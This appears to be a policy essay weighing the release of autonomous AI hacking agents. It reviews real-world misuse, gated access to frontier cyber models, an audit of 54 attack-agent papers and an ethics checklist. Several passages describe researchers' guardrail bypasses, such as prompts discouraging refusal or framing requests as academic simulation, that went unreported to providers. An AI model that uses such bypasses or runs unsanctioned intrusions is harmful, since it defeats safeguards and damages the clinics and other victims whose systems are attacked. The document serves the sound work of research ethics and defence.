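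Two attacks in July 2026 are much stronger evidence of real use. The first is the JadePuffer ransomware operation. For the second, Happe and colleagues cite a news report that an attacker used an open-source agent to break into Thailand's finance ministry autonomously. The report identifies the agent as Hermes, and Resecurity lists an agent of that name among AI coding agents, alongside Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

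If that is the same program, the Thai attacker used a general coding assistant, not a tool from offensive security research. The attack would then support the view that criminals can get comparable tools elsewhere, and it would be poor evidence that papers about attack agents cause break-ins. Happe and colleagues report nothing that connects the JadePuffer operation to a particular research publication.

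Most ordinary cybercriminals seem to have gained much less from AI, at least until recently. At the London conference where Babuta spoke, Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented a study of the cybercrime community from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025. Computer Weekly reports that the "dark AI" products advertised on forums, supposedly built or modified for crime, caused some excitement at first but had little effect.

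Forum members also tried ordinary products such as ChatGPT and Claude and reported their discoveries enthusiastically, but most lacked the basic technical skills to use them effectively for crime. They used AI for hobby projects and for the routine work of running a criminal business, which resembles that of any small start-up. Many had no need to bypass a guardrail because nothing they asked for looked like hacking.

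In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, most of these people were below the Goldilocks zone. The study is therefore reassuring about 2025 but less so about later years, because an agent that takes less skill to use lowers the bottom of the zone towards them. The study also ended at about the time a much stronger generation of models appeared. Skilled groups also have good reasons not to discuss their methods on a forum that researchers can read.

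The claim that attackers already have comparable means is therefore roughly right for states and for techniques any coding agent can carry out. It is weakest for a tool that works much better than the public alternatives, as Incalmo did in its developers' tests.

### Whether such tools have helped defenders more

Singer and colleagues cite two sources for their statement that dual-use technologies often benefit defenders more than attackers. One is Silic's *Dual-use open source security software in organizations* (2013), which draws on three independent data sources. It found that organisations used open-source security tools as a powerful defence, but that the tools' ease of use also made breaches easier.

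The study's abstract describes security awareness as the key to keeping the risk at the right level, which suggests that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on the organisation. The same tools may help a firm with alert staff and harm a careless one. The abstract does not say that defenders gained more. Singer and colleagues cite the study again to support their decision to go ahead, but mixed effects don't show whether that decision was right.

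The other citation is to Rad's 2015 article *The Sword and the Shield*, whose subtitle describes hacking tools as both offensive weapons and defensive tools. Singer and colleagues give no finding or figure from it. They add examples such as fuzzing, which feeds a program odd inputs to make it fail. Defenders patch the bugs that fuzzing reveals, and attackers exploit them. The example shows that both sides can use the same technique, but it doesn't show which side gained more.

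Publication has plainly helped defenders in some cases, such as that of Mimikatz, a tool that steals passwords from Windows computers. According to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, the tool's developer published it after intelligence agents stole it from him at a conference in Russia. Many defensive products can now counter it effectively. In this case, at least one dangerous attacker had the tool before publication, and a fairly small number of companies could build protection for everyone else.

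Attackers who copy public code also leave traces. Litvak showed that defenders can write detection rules from the code of public tools, because code is harder to disguise than the text inside a program. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that Litvak's company searched for one public code library and found many samples from the Lazarus hacking group that other products had almost entirely missed. The search would not have worked if the group had written all its own code.

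AI agents probably weaken defenders' advantage in recognising attack code, because a model can write new code for each target. Defenders can still recognise the agent's scaffold by its own code if the attacker runs it on a victim's machine, but many agents run on the attacker's computer.

The historical record also captures malicious use better than defensive use. Criminals who use Metasploit leave malware samples or control servers that can be counted, but those counts don't show when a tester uses it to find a vulnerability and gets the owner to fix it. Neither counts of malicious use nor a few defensive successes can therefore prove which side gained more.

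### When publication favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe started from the dispute over GPT-2, whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called its staged release "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on that field, arguing that attackers could easily build their own models and that defenders needed to study the danger.

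Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that rules for disclosing software flaws carry over to AI. The table lists the main factors they consider and what they say about each for software flaws. The last column is a rough judgement of how the factors apply to published attack agents, which Shevlane and Dafoe did not discuss.

| Factor | A single software flaw | A published AI attack agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Quite likely, since flaws are plentiful and easier to find than a scientific discovery | States can; many criminals can do so only in part |
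| How much skill does it take to use? | Often little, once exploit code exists | Little and falling, if the code is public |
| Does an effective defence exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Many separate measures, such as updates and better passwords |
| How easily does the defence spread? | Often through automatic updates | Mostly one organisation at a time |
| Will more people work on a defence? | Yes, starting with the maker | Vendors and large firms will; small ones rarely can |

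Their main reason for treating AI differently is that attackers often use it to exploit human habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. A software update cannot stop people from recognising each other by voice. A program could try to detect artificial voices, but it might have to listen in on calls and use a lot of computing power, and it might sometimes flag real people.

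Attackers can also use detection tools to learn how to avoid being caught. Grover's developers found that fake news articles written by the model were harder to catch once they had passed its detector, unless the detector could train on many such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to give the detector to everyone. Attack agents raise a similar problem, since a criminal can test an agent privately against a public detection tool and adjust it until it evades detection.

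Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But their argument about human habits applies only partly to agents that break into computers. It covers an agent that writes deceptive emails, but an agent that exploits old flaws and weak passwords attacks digital systems, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider the easiest to repair.

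For attack agents, the difficulty is getting the repair to everyone. The closest comparison in their paper is from 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and each building's owner had to do this separately. Computer owners are better off because they can run the published agent on their own network to find vulnerabilities, and the repairs are often cheap, but someone still has to repair every vulnerable system.

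Shevlane and Dafoe also stress that they consider only effects on security. A paper that slightly helps attackers may still be worth publishing for its scientific value or because it lets the public hold AI companies to account. Researchers who justify publication by these benefits should say so, and shouldn't claim that publishing makes everyone more secure.

### Whether the benefits reach those who bear the risk

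Some security professionals dispute the idea that everyone can download a free tool and defend themselves. In a comment on Venture in Security, the TaoSecurity blogger wrote that offensive tools benefit only a "security one percent" and currently do the whole field more harm than good. Miessler, in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, writes that if most people have no security team, it may not matter that a defence exists in theory, and releasing more tools could be like leaving guns in a bad neighbourhood.

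A free security tool doesn't help every organisation that can afford the staff to run it. *Information Security and Open Source Dual Use Security Software* (Silic and Back, 2013) found that large organisations tended to avoid open-source security tools, although the finding is old and large firms now use a great deal of open-source software.

People without security teams can benefit indirectly. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* describes ethical hackers as an emerging form of regulation that holds companies and governments to their claims about safety, security and privacy. A parent who can't test a toy that contains a microphone benefits when a hacker tests it and the maker has to fix it. This works best when the research names a product, because a paper about an agent that broke into emulated networks doesn't put pressure on anyone in particular.

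An organisation that can defend itself may have too little reason to do so, because much of the loss from a break-in falls on others. Patients wait longer for treatment if criminals shut down a hospital's computers, and customers deal with the fraud if their records are stolen. A town uses its residents' taxes to rebuild its systems, and a company may recover its costs through higher prices. The credit bureau Equifax, whose breach Incalmo's tests imitated, held records on people who had never chosen to deal with it.

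In the invented example of a clinic whose risk rises from 5% to 5.5%, publication adds $1,000 to the clinic's expected yearly loss. If a breach also costs its patients $300,000, their expected yearly loss rises by $1,500. A fix that reverses the increase would therefore save society $2,500 a year. If the fix costs $1,200 a year, it is worth buying for society but not for the clinic, which saves only $1,000. The clinic may therefore rationally do nothing, even if it has read and understood the paper.

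An author who counts the organisations that could act on a finding will therefore overestimate how many do. Liability rules or security requirements could make the clinic take account of its patients' losses, but these measures depend on governments. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote a 2026 US National Academies publication on AI and cybersecurity, says in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* that unless incentives reward security, the field will keep giving it less attention than the deployment of new capabilities.

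The claim that benefits reach the people at risk therefore has the weakest support of the three premises. It holds reasonably well when a supplier can protect all its customers with one update. It mostly fails for patients and residents who can't choose the defence or see whether anyone has installed it.

### Harm that grows after publication

All three premises concern the moment of release, but an attack agent can become more dangerous later, as cochise did when newer models made it 16 to 25 times as successful. An agent that improves 25-fold must have started with a success rate of 4% or less, so it would have been accurate to call it ineffective at release. An agent that got into two of 100 test networks would get into 50 after such an improvement.

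This undermines an argument that Happe and colleagues say authors often make, that their prototype doesn't work well enough for real criminals to misuse it. That describes the agent with one particular model. It may work better with next year's model, and nobody can recall the code by then. Happe and colleagues don't think it's fair to blame authors for abilities they could not have foreseen. But after the jump of November 2025, authors can hardly say they didn't expect better models.

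Authors can roughly estimate the trend by testing the agent with several generations of models. Happe and colleagues recommend at least two models, so that readers can see how much of the success comes from the scaffold. If the success rate rises from 2% with last year's model to 15% with this year's, authors should assume a much higher rate than either when they weigh the harm. The benefit may also rise, because network owners can run the agent with the better model and test their networks again. But owners benefit only if they repeat the test and make the repairs, while an attacker only has to find an owner who hasn't done so.

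This growth is limited because better models also make it easier to build a new scaffold or to do without a special one. Resecurity describes a 2026 comparison of nine scaffolds and ten models on XBOW's set of 104 web-hacking challenges. Three public scaffolds, including HexStrike and PentestGPT, each solved 101 or 102 of the challenges at best, so withholding one of them would protect nobody.

Those scores deserve some caution. Resecurity also cites an audit in which 39 of the 104 challenges failed to build on a clean computer. It found that results depend heavily on the test setup and on counting only the best of several attempts. Nearly perfect scores may also mean the challenges were too easy to separate good scaffolds from excellent ones, so the choice of scaffold could still matter a great deal on harder targets.

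The harm that releasing an agent adds, beyond what would have happened anyway, may rise and then fall. It is small while no model is good enough to run the agent. It grows once a suitable model appears and the agent can do things that other tools can't. It shrinks when general-purpose agents catch up, even though criminals may by then be using the published agent more than ever. Researchers who hold back their code during the middle period could prevent some harm, but they would have to guess when that period begins and ends.

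### Who has the advantage in 2026

Happe and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, although AI could eventually give many more organisations access to security testing. Their main reason is that attacking costs less than defending. They cite research on attackers who plant new flaws in software through malicious patches or bug fixes. Such an attack cost roughly a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated defences detected only about 62% of cases. The ratio doesn't apply to every kind of attack, but checking work by hand is expensive in other areas too.

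The paper's best evidence that defenders gain comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, almost 20 times its 2025 average of 21.5 a month. Claude Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the fixes in a single release. Firefox users normally get fixes through automatic updates, but few hospitals or town councils have anything comparable for the rest of their software.

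The National Academies' publication reaches a similar conclusion, based on expert judgement rather than measurements of attacks. In the near term, AI is likely to favour attackers because it reduces the time, expertise and effort an attack takes. In the longer term, defenders could find and patch flaws, detect intruders and respond to them continuously rather than periodically. Paul England, another co-author, says the main task is to shorten the transition between the two. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the publication says restricting the most advanced models may give defenders more time, but it places more emphasis on building resilient systems.

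Joshua Saxe disagrees about the near term in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He also argues that a skilled, well-funded team has less to gain from AI because it can already break into any organisation it wants. Defenders have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, in his view, because they are losing. He expects restrictions on the best models to hurt mainly defenders, because attackers can use open-weight models that are only a few months behind.

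Saxe also pointed out on 1 July 2026 that AI had been able to write deceptive messages for several years without transforming crime. That month, the press reported on JadePuffer and the Thai finance ministry. These two incidents weaken the claim that AI mostly improves existing methods, though they don't amount to the sudden crisis that Saxe says has not happened.

The argument about skilled teams is sound, but it covers only attackers above the Goldilocks zone. Less skilled attackers may gain far more, and the small organisations they target are the least able to adopt AI quickly. Saxe recognises that the outcome depends on who adopts the technology, how and how fast. Saxe wants defenders to use AI for repairs such as closing exposed administration pages and updating old software, which would help a clinic a great deal if someone did the work there.

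Other security professionals reject the gloomiest forecasts. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, quotes several who think companies can manage the danger with familiar measures, such as monitoring agents and limiting their permissions. Ciaran Martin, who used to lead the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dismissed a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year. Martin objected that the warning didn't explain how the swarm would spread, survive or escape the police. These criticisms are about catastrophe, and AI could still double the number of clinics that lose their records without causing one.

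Saxe's case for wide access doesn't easily extend to publishing attack agents. For closed-weight models, Saxe wants monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response, none of which is possible once someone runs a published agent on an open-weight model at home. Saxe also supports releasing stronger American open-weight models, but concedes that they can give attackers "more capability in the shadows". Saxe argues that depending on Chinese models would be more dangerous. That argument is about models and gives no reason to publish a particular attack tool.

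Saxe and the National Academies agree that defenders could eventually gain more than attackers, but disagree about how soon and whether restrictions help in the meantime. For a team about to release an attack agent, the answer depends on the agent's targets. If it mainly breaks software that updates itself, the software's makers can use the findings to protect users within weeks, and Saxe's optimism is reasonable. If it mainly exploits neglected servers and reused passwords, attackers could keep their near-term advantage for years, because someone, such as a clinic's only administrator, still has to replace them even as models improve.

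## Forms of release and what each does to each group

A team that has built an attack agent can release different parts of its work to different people at different times. The university team with the clinic agent, for example, could report its success rate in a paper, send the prompts to the model provider, let the makers of booking software run the code, and put the code online a year later.

The table compares six forms of release. The comparisons are rough judgements that assume the agent uses known flaws and weak passwords, as most published agents do.

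| Form of release | Model providers | Software owners and maintainers | Security vendors and testers | Policymakers | Society at large | Attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figures only | Learn of a problem they can't reproduce | Can judge the urgency but not test their systems | Get little to build on | Get a number nobody can check | Gains only if the warning leads to repairs | Learn which model and targets to try |
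| Method without prompts | Can look for that pattern of misuse | Large firms can rebuild the test | Can rebuild the tool with some work | Can ask experts to judge the claim | Gains some protection at some risk | Can rebuild the tool if skilled |
| Full code | Can reproduce the attack, but so can everyone else | Can test at once if they have staff | Get a free tool and a free competitor | Can have others check the figures | Faces the largest benefits and risks | Need little skill and can swap in better models |
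| Gated access | Can reproduce the attack if admitted | Gain if admitted; others wait for fixes | Gain an advantage over rivals if admitted | Depend on admitted experts | Gains if those admitted protect many people | Have to get past the gate or wait for an equivalent |
| Delayed release after notice to providers | Get time to add safeguards | Get no extra time unless somebody warns them too | Can prepare only if told early | Get evidence they can check, but later | Faces less risk at release but waits for benefits | Get the same material later |
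| No release | Learn nothing unless told privately | Learn nothing | Lose a tool and avoid a competitor | Decide without the evidence | Keeps its existing risk | Gain nothing from this team |

Gated access can mean two things. If a team keeps the agent on its own server and lets vetted users send it tasks, it can log what they do and cut off anyone who misuses it. Happe and colleagues call this *structured access*, a term they take from Shevlane. If the team sends out copies of the code instead, it can't take them back, and one careless recipient can make the code public. Sending only a compiled program helps little because language models can now turn such programs back into readable source code.

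Delay also works differently for agents. For a single software flaw, the convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. An attack agent has no patch to wait for. The team could wait until the provider's classifier can detect the agent, but the classifier won't stop someone who runs the agent on an open-weight model. Newer models may also make the agent much more capable during the delay, as they did with cochise. A team that delays should therefore test the agent again before releasing it.

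### What researchers reported in 54 papers

For their audit, Happe and Cito looked for papers whose main contribution is an AI agent that carries out attacks. In June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed research, and kept 35 of 215 results. Many papers in this field appear only as preprints, so they also screened 186 papers that cite PentestGPT or their own 2023 prototype, and kept another 19. They required every paper to report an actual test, and excluded papers on chatbots that only give advice or programs that write exploits without carrying out an attack.

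Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven points. Ten correspond to conference rules for 2026, and the eleventh was whether the authors had considered future models. Happe coded all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then coded the papers with the same instructions, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

| What the paper reported | Number of papers | Share |
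| --- | --- | --- |
| Precautions that protect the experiment | 49 | 91% |
| Dual use | 31 | 57% |
| Both benefits and harms | 24 | 44% |
| Release of the source code | 21 | 39% |
| Use of a guardrail bypass | 9 | 17% |
| A concrete mitigation against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision | 4 | 7% |
| Release withheld or limited for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
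| A warning that better models increase the potential for abuse | 2 | 4% |
| Disclosure of a guardrail bypass to the provider | 0 | 0% |

Researchers recognised dual use about four times as often as they reported a concrete step against misuse. 91% of the papers describe precautions such as an isolated test network or human approval of commands, but these protect the experiment, not a hospital that a criminal attacks with the published code.

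The 15% figure depends on a strict definition. Happe and Cito counted a mitigation as concrete if the researchers disclosed a vulnerability or bypass, withheld or limited the release for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers, such as decoys that waste an agent's time. They did not count general advice to secure systems, though they acknowledge that most of these agents use old attacks, which such advice helps to stop. If general advice is included, about a third of the papers offer some mitigation.

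The most generous estimate also counts every unreleased agent as a deliberate precaution, which raises the share to 70%. The true share of teams that tried to prevent misuse could be far above 15%, but the papers do not show it.

Researchers who released code or prompts recognised dual use in 70% of their 27 papers, compared with 44% of the other 27 papers. They also offered some kind of countermeasure more often, at 41% compared with 26%. With so few papers, these differences could be due to chance.

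The audit has several limits. It measures what researchers reported, so a team that warned OpenAI privately but left this out of its paper counts as not having warned anyone. One person did the first round of coding, and the paper doesn't report how often the human and AI coders agreed. Five of the 54 papers are by Happe or Cito and their colleagues. The results don't cover benchmarks, which may be released differently. Most of the papers appeared before the 2026 conference rules, so the figures can't show whether those rules work.

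### Guardrail bypasses that nobody reported

Researchers used a guardrail bypass in nine papers and did not say in any of them that they had told the provider. This practice dates back to the field's beginnings. PentestGPT and the 2023 prototype by Happe and Cito both used prompts that discouraged the model from refusing, and both teams released their code. A provider could have found the wording there, but only if it knew where to look, and criminals could find it just as easily. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see a bypass as a by-product of their work rather than a finding.

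*ADVERSA* (2026), a paper on how guardrails weaken over long conversations, reports that some harmful requests to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI succeeded when they were presented as academic work or as a simulation. The researchers withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers, but did not warn the providers because the general technique was already known.

These two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording would help an attacker, it would also help a provider check whether its classifiers block that wording, and sending it would take one email. The researcher may have expected little response, since more companies in Piao and colleagues' study excluded bypass reports than accepted them. But a provider can still use a report that its bug bounty won't pay for.

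*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) studied bypasses built from simulated conversations. The researchers published their strategy and evaluation method, but shared the full database of successful prompt templates only with the affected providers. This was a better approach because the providers got the most useful material and other researchers could still examine the method.

The paper acknowledges that attackers could adapt its general ideas. The method searches for bypasses, so a skilled attacker could presumably rebuild the search and generate new templates. Withholding the database therefore works best against less skilled attackers, and helps mainly until the providers respond.

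### A full release that was easy to defend

Happe and colleagues released all their material for *LLMs as Hackers* under an open-source licence. The paper's agent is useful only to someone who already has an account on the target machine, and it uses kinds of attack that testers look up on public websites. It is a simple loop that a competent attacker could have rebuilt quickly from the paper, so keeping the code private would have prevented little harm.

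However, the release did add an agent that carries out the attack itself, while existing Linux tools for this task mostly collected information and left the attack to a person. Metasploit's developers had dropped its automatic exploitation feature in 2011, partly because it damaged systems in its default mode. Happe and colleagues could have published the test machines and the recorded runs, and given the agent only to researchers who asked. Others could then have tested new models on the same machines, though they would have had to write or request an agent.

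The full release was reasonable for a weak agent in 2023. The same decision would be harder to defend for a new agent running on a 2026 model, even if its code were just as simple.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave only its Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos Preview but published a great deal about the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find flaws. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

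Anthropic announced the results while over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave technical details only for some patched flaws, such as a 27-year-old one that let attackers remotely crash computers running the OpenBSD operating system. For many others, it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a document containing the details. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash and confirm that the company had the details in April.

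The hashes kept the details secret, but the announcement revealed that AI could find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This was an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, though probably a small one, because attackers already knew that browsers were worth searching. Readers also couldn't judge from the hashes how serious the hidden flaws were.

The partners had to keep their findings confidential until May, when Anthropic allowed them to publish (ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*). This matters to everyone without access, because a small software maker can learn from a partner's mistakes only if the partner is allowed to describe them.

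Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives figures for the open-source projects that the company itself searched. The model flagged 6,202 flaws it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. If the checked flaws are typical, this partly answers Khlaaf's complaint about missing false-positive rates.

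Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic points out that most of the reports were recent and that it may have missed some patches. Still, if the company had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while maintainers were working through the reports.

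Anthropic has since widened access. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October it opened an expanded programme with three levels of access, and qualifying security professionals can apply.

### The restricted functions of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, but restricted its most dangerous functions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model with this rating can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got the model first, and paying users and developers were to follow within days. According to Android Central's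 *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the released version can review code for security problems but blocks requests to create exploits.

A small group of testers got the full cybersecurity functions. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI plans to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it is confident that the safeguards are well calibrated.

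This approach helps more defenders than the launch of Glasswing did. A company that writes booking software for clinics can use Astra to check its code without being chosen as a partner. But every user also has access to a model with the restricted skills, so a good enough guardrail bypass could unlock some of those skills. People outside Glasswing couldn't try this with Mythos Preview because they had no access to it.

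OpenAI gave thousands of developers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version adapted for defensive work, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a few companies. It first released the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure (Neowin). Stricter access makes sense for a stronger model, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in who gets access. Fortune reports that the company sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

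### Where gated access can fail

Outsiders can't reproduce a test on a model or agent they can't use. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic described Mythos Preview in a 244-page model card, the company's first for a model it did not sell. The card contained a great many results, most of which readers could not check.

Independent testers can verify some results even when the system isn't public. AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, and outside firms checked many of the reported flaws. A conference could let a few reviewers run an attack agent without releasing it. These checks help policymakers, who mainly need to know whether a figure is right. They do less for other researchers, who can't build on an agent that only reviewers have seen. Even a public agent's results may not be reproducible if it depends on a closed-weight model, because the provider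 can change or withdraw the model.

**Unfair selection.** Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. By June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, roughly one for every thousand that may need it. Anthropic chose them largely by how many people an attack on their software could harm. For most of those it added in June, it estimated that an attack could harm over 100 million people.

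This rule works well for shared software. A flaw that a partner fixes in Linux can protect a clinic that has never heard of Glasswing. But the rule doesn't fix the clinic's reused passwords. It also gives vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks experience with the model that smaller rivals can't get.

Politics also affects who gets access. Happe and colleagues cite an April news report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit more companies. After the US export order in June, Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it (Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA advises 27 countries, so it has at least as strong a claim to such a tool as a single company.

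Published criteria and open applications would make selection fairer, and Anthropic's October programme is a step in that direction. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Happe and colleagues mention international oversight modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but think the current political climate favours an arms race.

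Within weeks of Mythos Preview's launch, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had gained access to it. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating possible access through an outside contractor's systems and said it had so far found no breach beyond them (CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Bloomberg relied on one unnamed source, so it is uncertain what these people could do with the model.

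A provider can cut off intruders as long as the model stays on its servers, and a few intruders with access for a few weeks are less dangerous than a public release. Admitting more organisations makes the programme fairer but harder to secure. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

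In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If that is right, or if open-weight models are as close behind as Saxe thinks, gated access gives defenders less than a year's head start.

The value of that head start depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. If they fix 15% of the remaining flaws every month, they will have fixed 39% if attackers get a comparable model after three months, 62% if it takes six and 86% if it takes 12. If they fix nothing, gated access only postpones the attacks. Repairs made during the head start are the best reply to the objection that restrictions are pointless because other models will catch up, so a provider should help with repairs as well as restrict access. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations when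 it launched Glasswing, compared with the $100 million in credits it offered for using the model.

University teams lack a provider's staff and systems for vetting users. They often offer material "on request", as Fang and colleagues did with their prompt, without saying who qualifies. A team could at least decide who qualifies before publication. It might accept requests from software maintainers and national incident response centres, verify each request through an official address, and keep a list of recipients.

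### A checklist for ethics statements

Happe and Cito turn the conference rules and their own findings into a checklist for papers about attack agents. It asks researchers to:

1. Include an ethics section with its own title.
2. Identify several stakeholders and explain how the work affects each.
3. Weigh benefits against harms, and state why they continued the research and published it.
4. Reduce each harm or document that it remains, both during the experiment and after release.
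5. Describe concrete ways in which someone could misuse the agent.
6. Explain how better models could change the analysis.
7. Consult an ethics board if the work involves people or other parties' systems, or if the agent reaches its target over the public internet.
8. Disclose new vulnerabilities to the software's maker and guardrail bypasses to the model provider.
9. Advise defenders on how to protect themselves against the agent.

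The sixth item and the parts about the public internet and guardrail bypasses are new. Happe and Cito also want the conferences to ask less about who could be harmed and more about which concrete steps prevent the harm and what remaining harm the researchers accept.

Happe and Cito argue that conferences should ask explicitly about the conditions of release, but their own checklist has no item for this. Researchers could fill the gap with a short release plan that states who gets the figures, method, prompts, code and any trained model, when, and why.

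The clinic team might publish the success rates and the defensive advice for everyone. It would give the model provider any guardrail bypass before publication, and it would let the makers of the booking software run the agent on the team's server. After a year, the team would decide whether to release the code, once it had tested the agent with the latest models and asked the software makers how many clinics had installed their updates.
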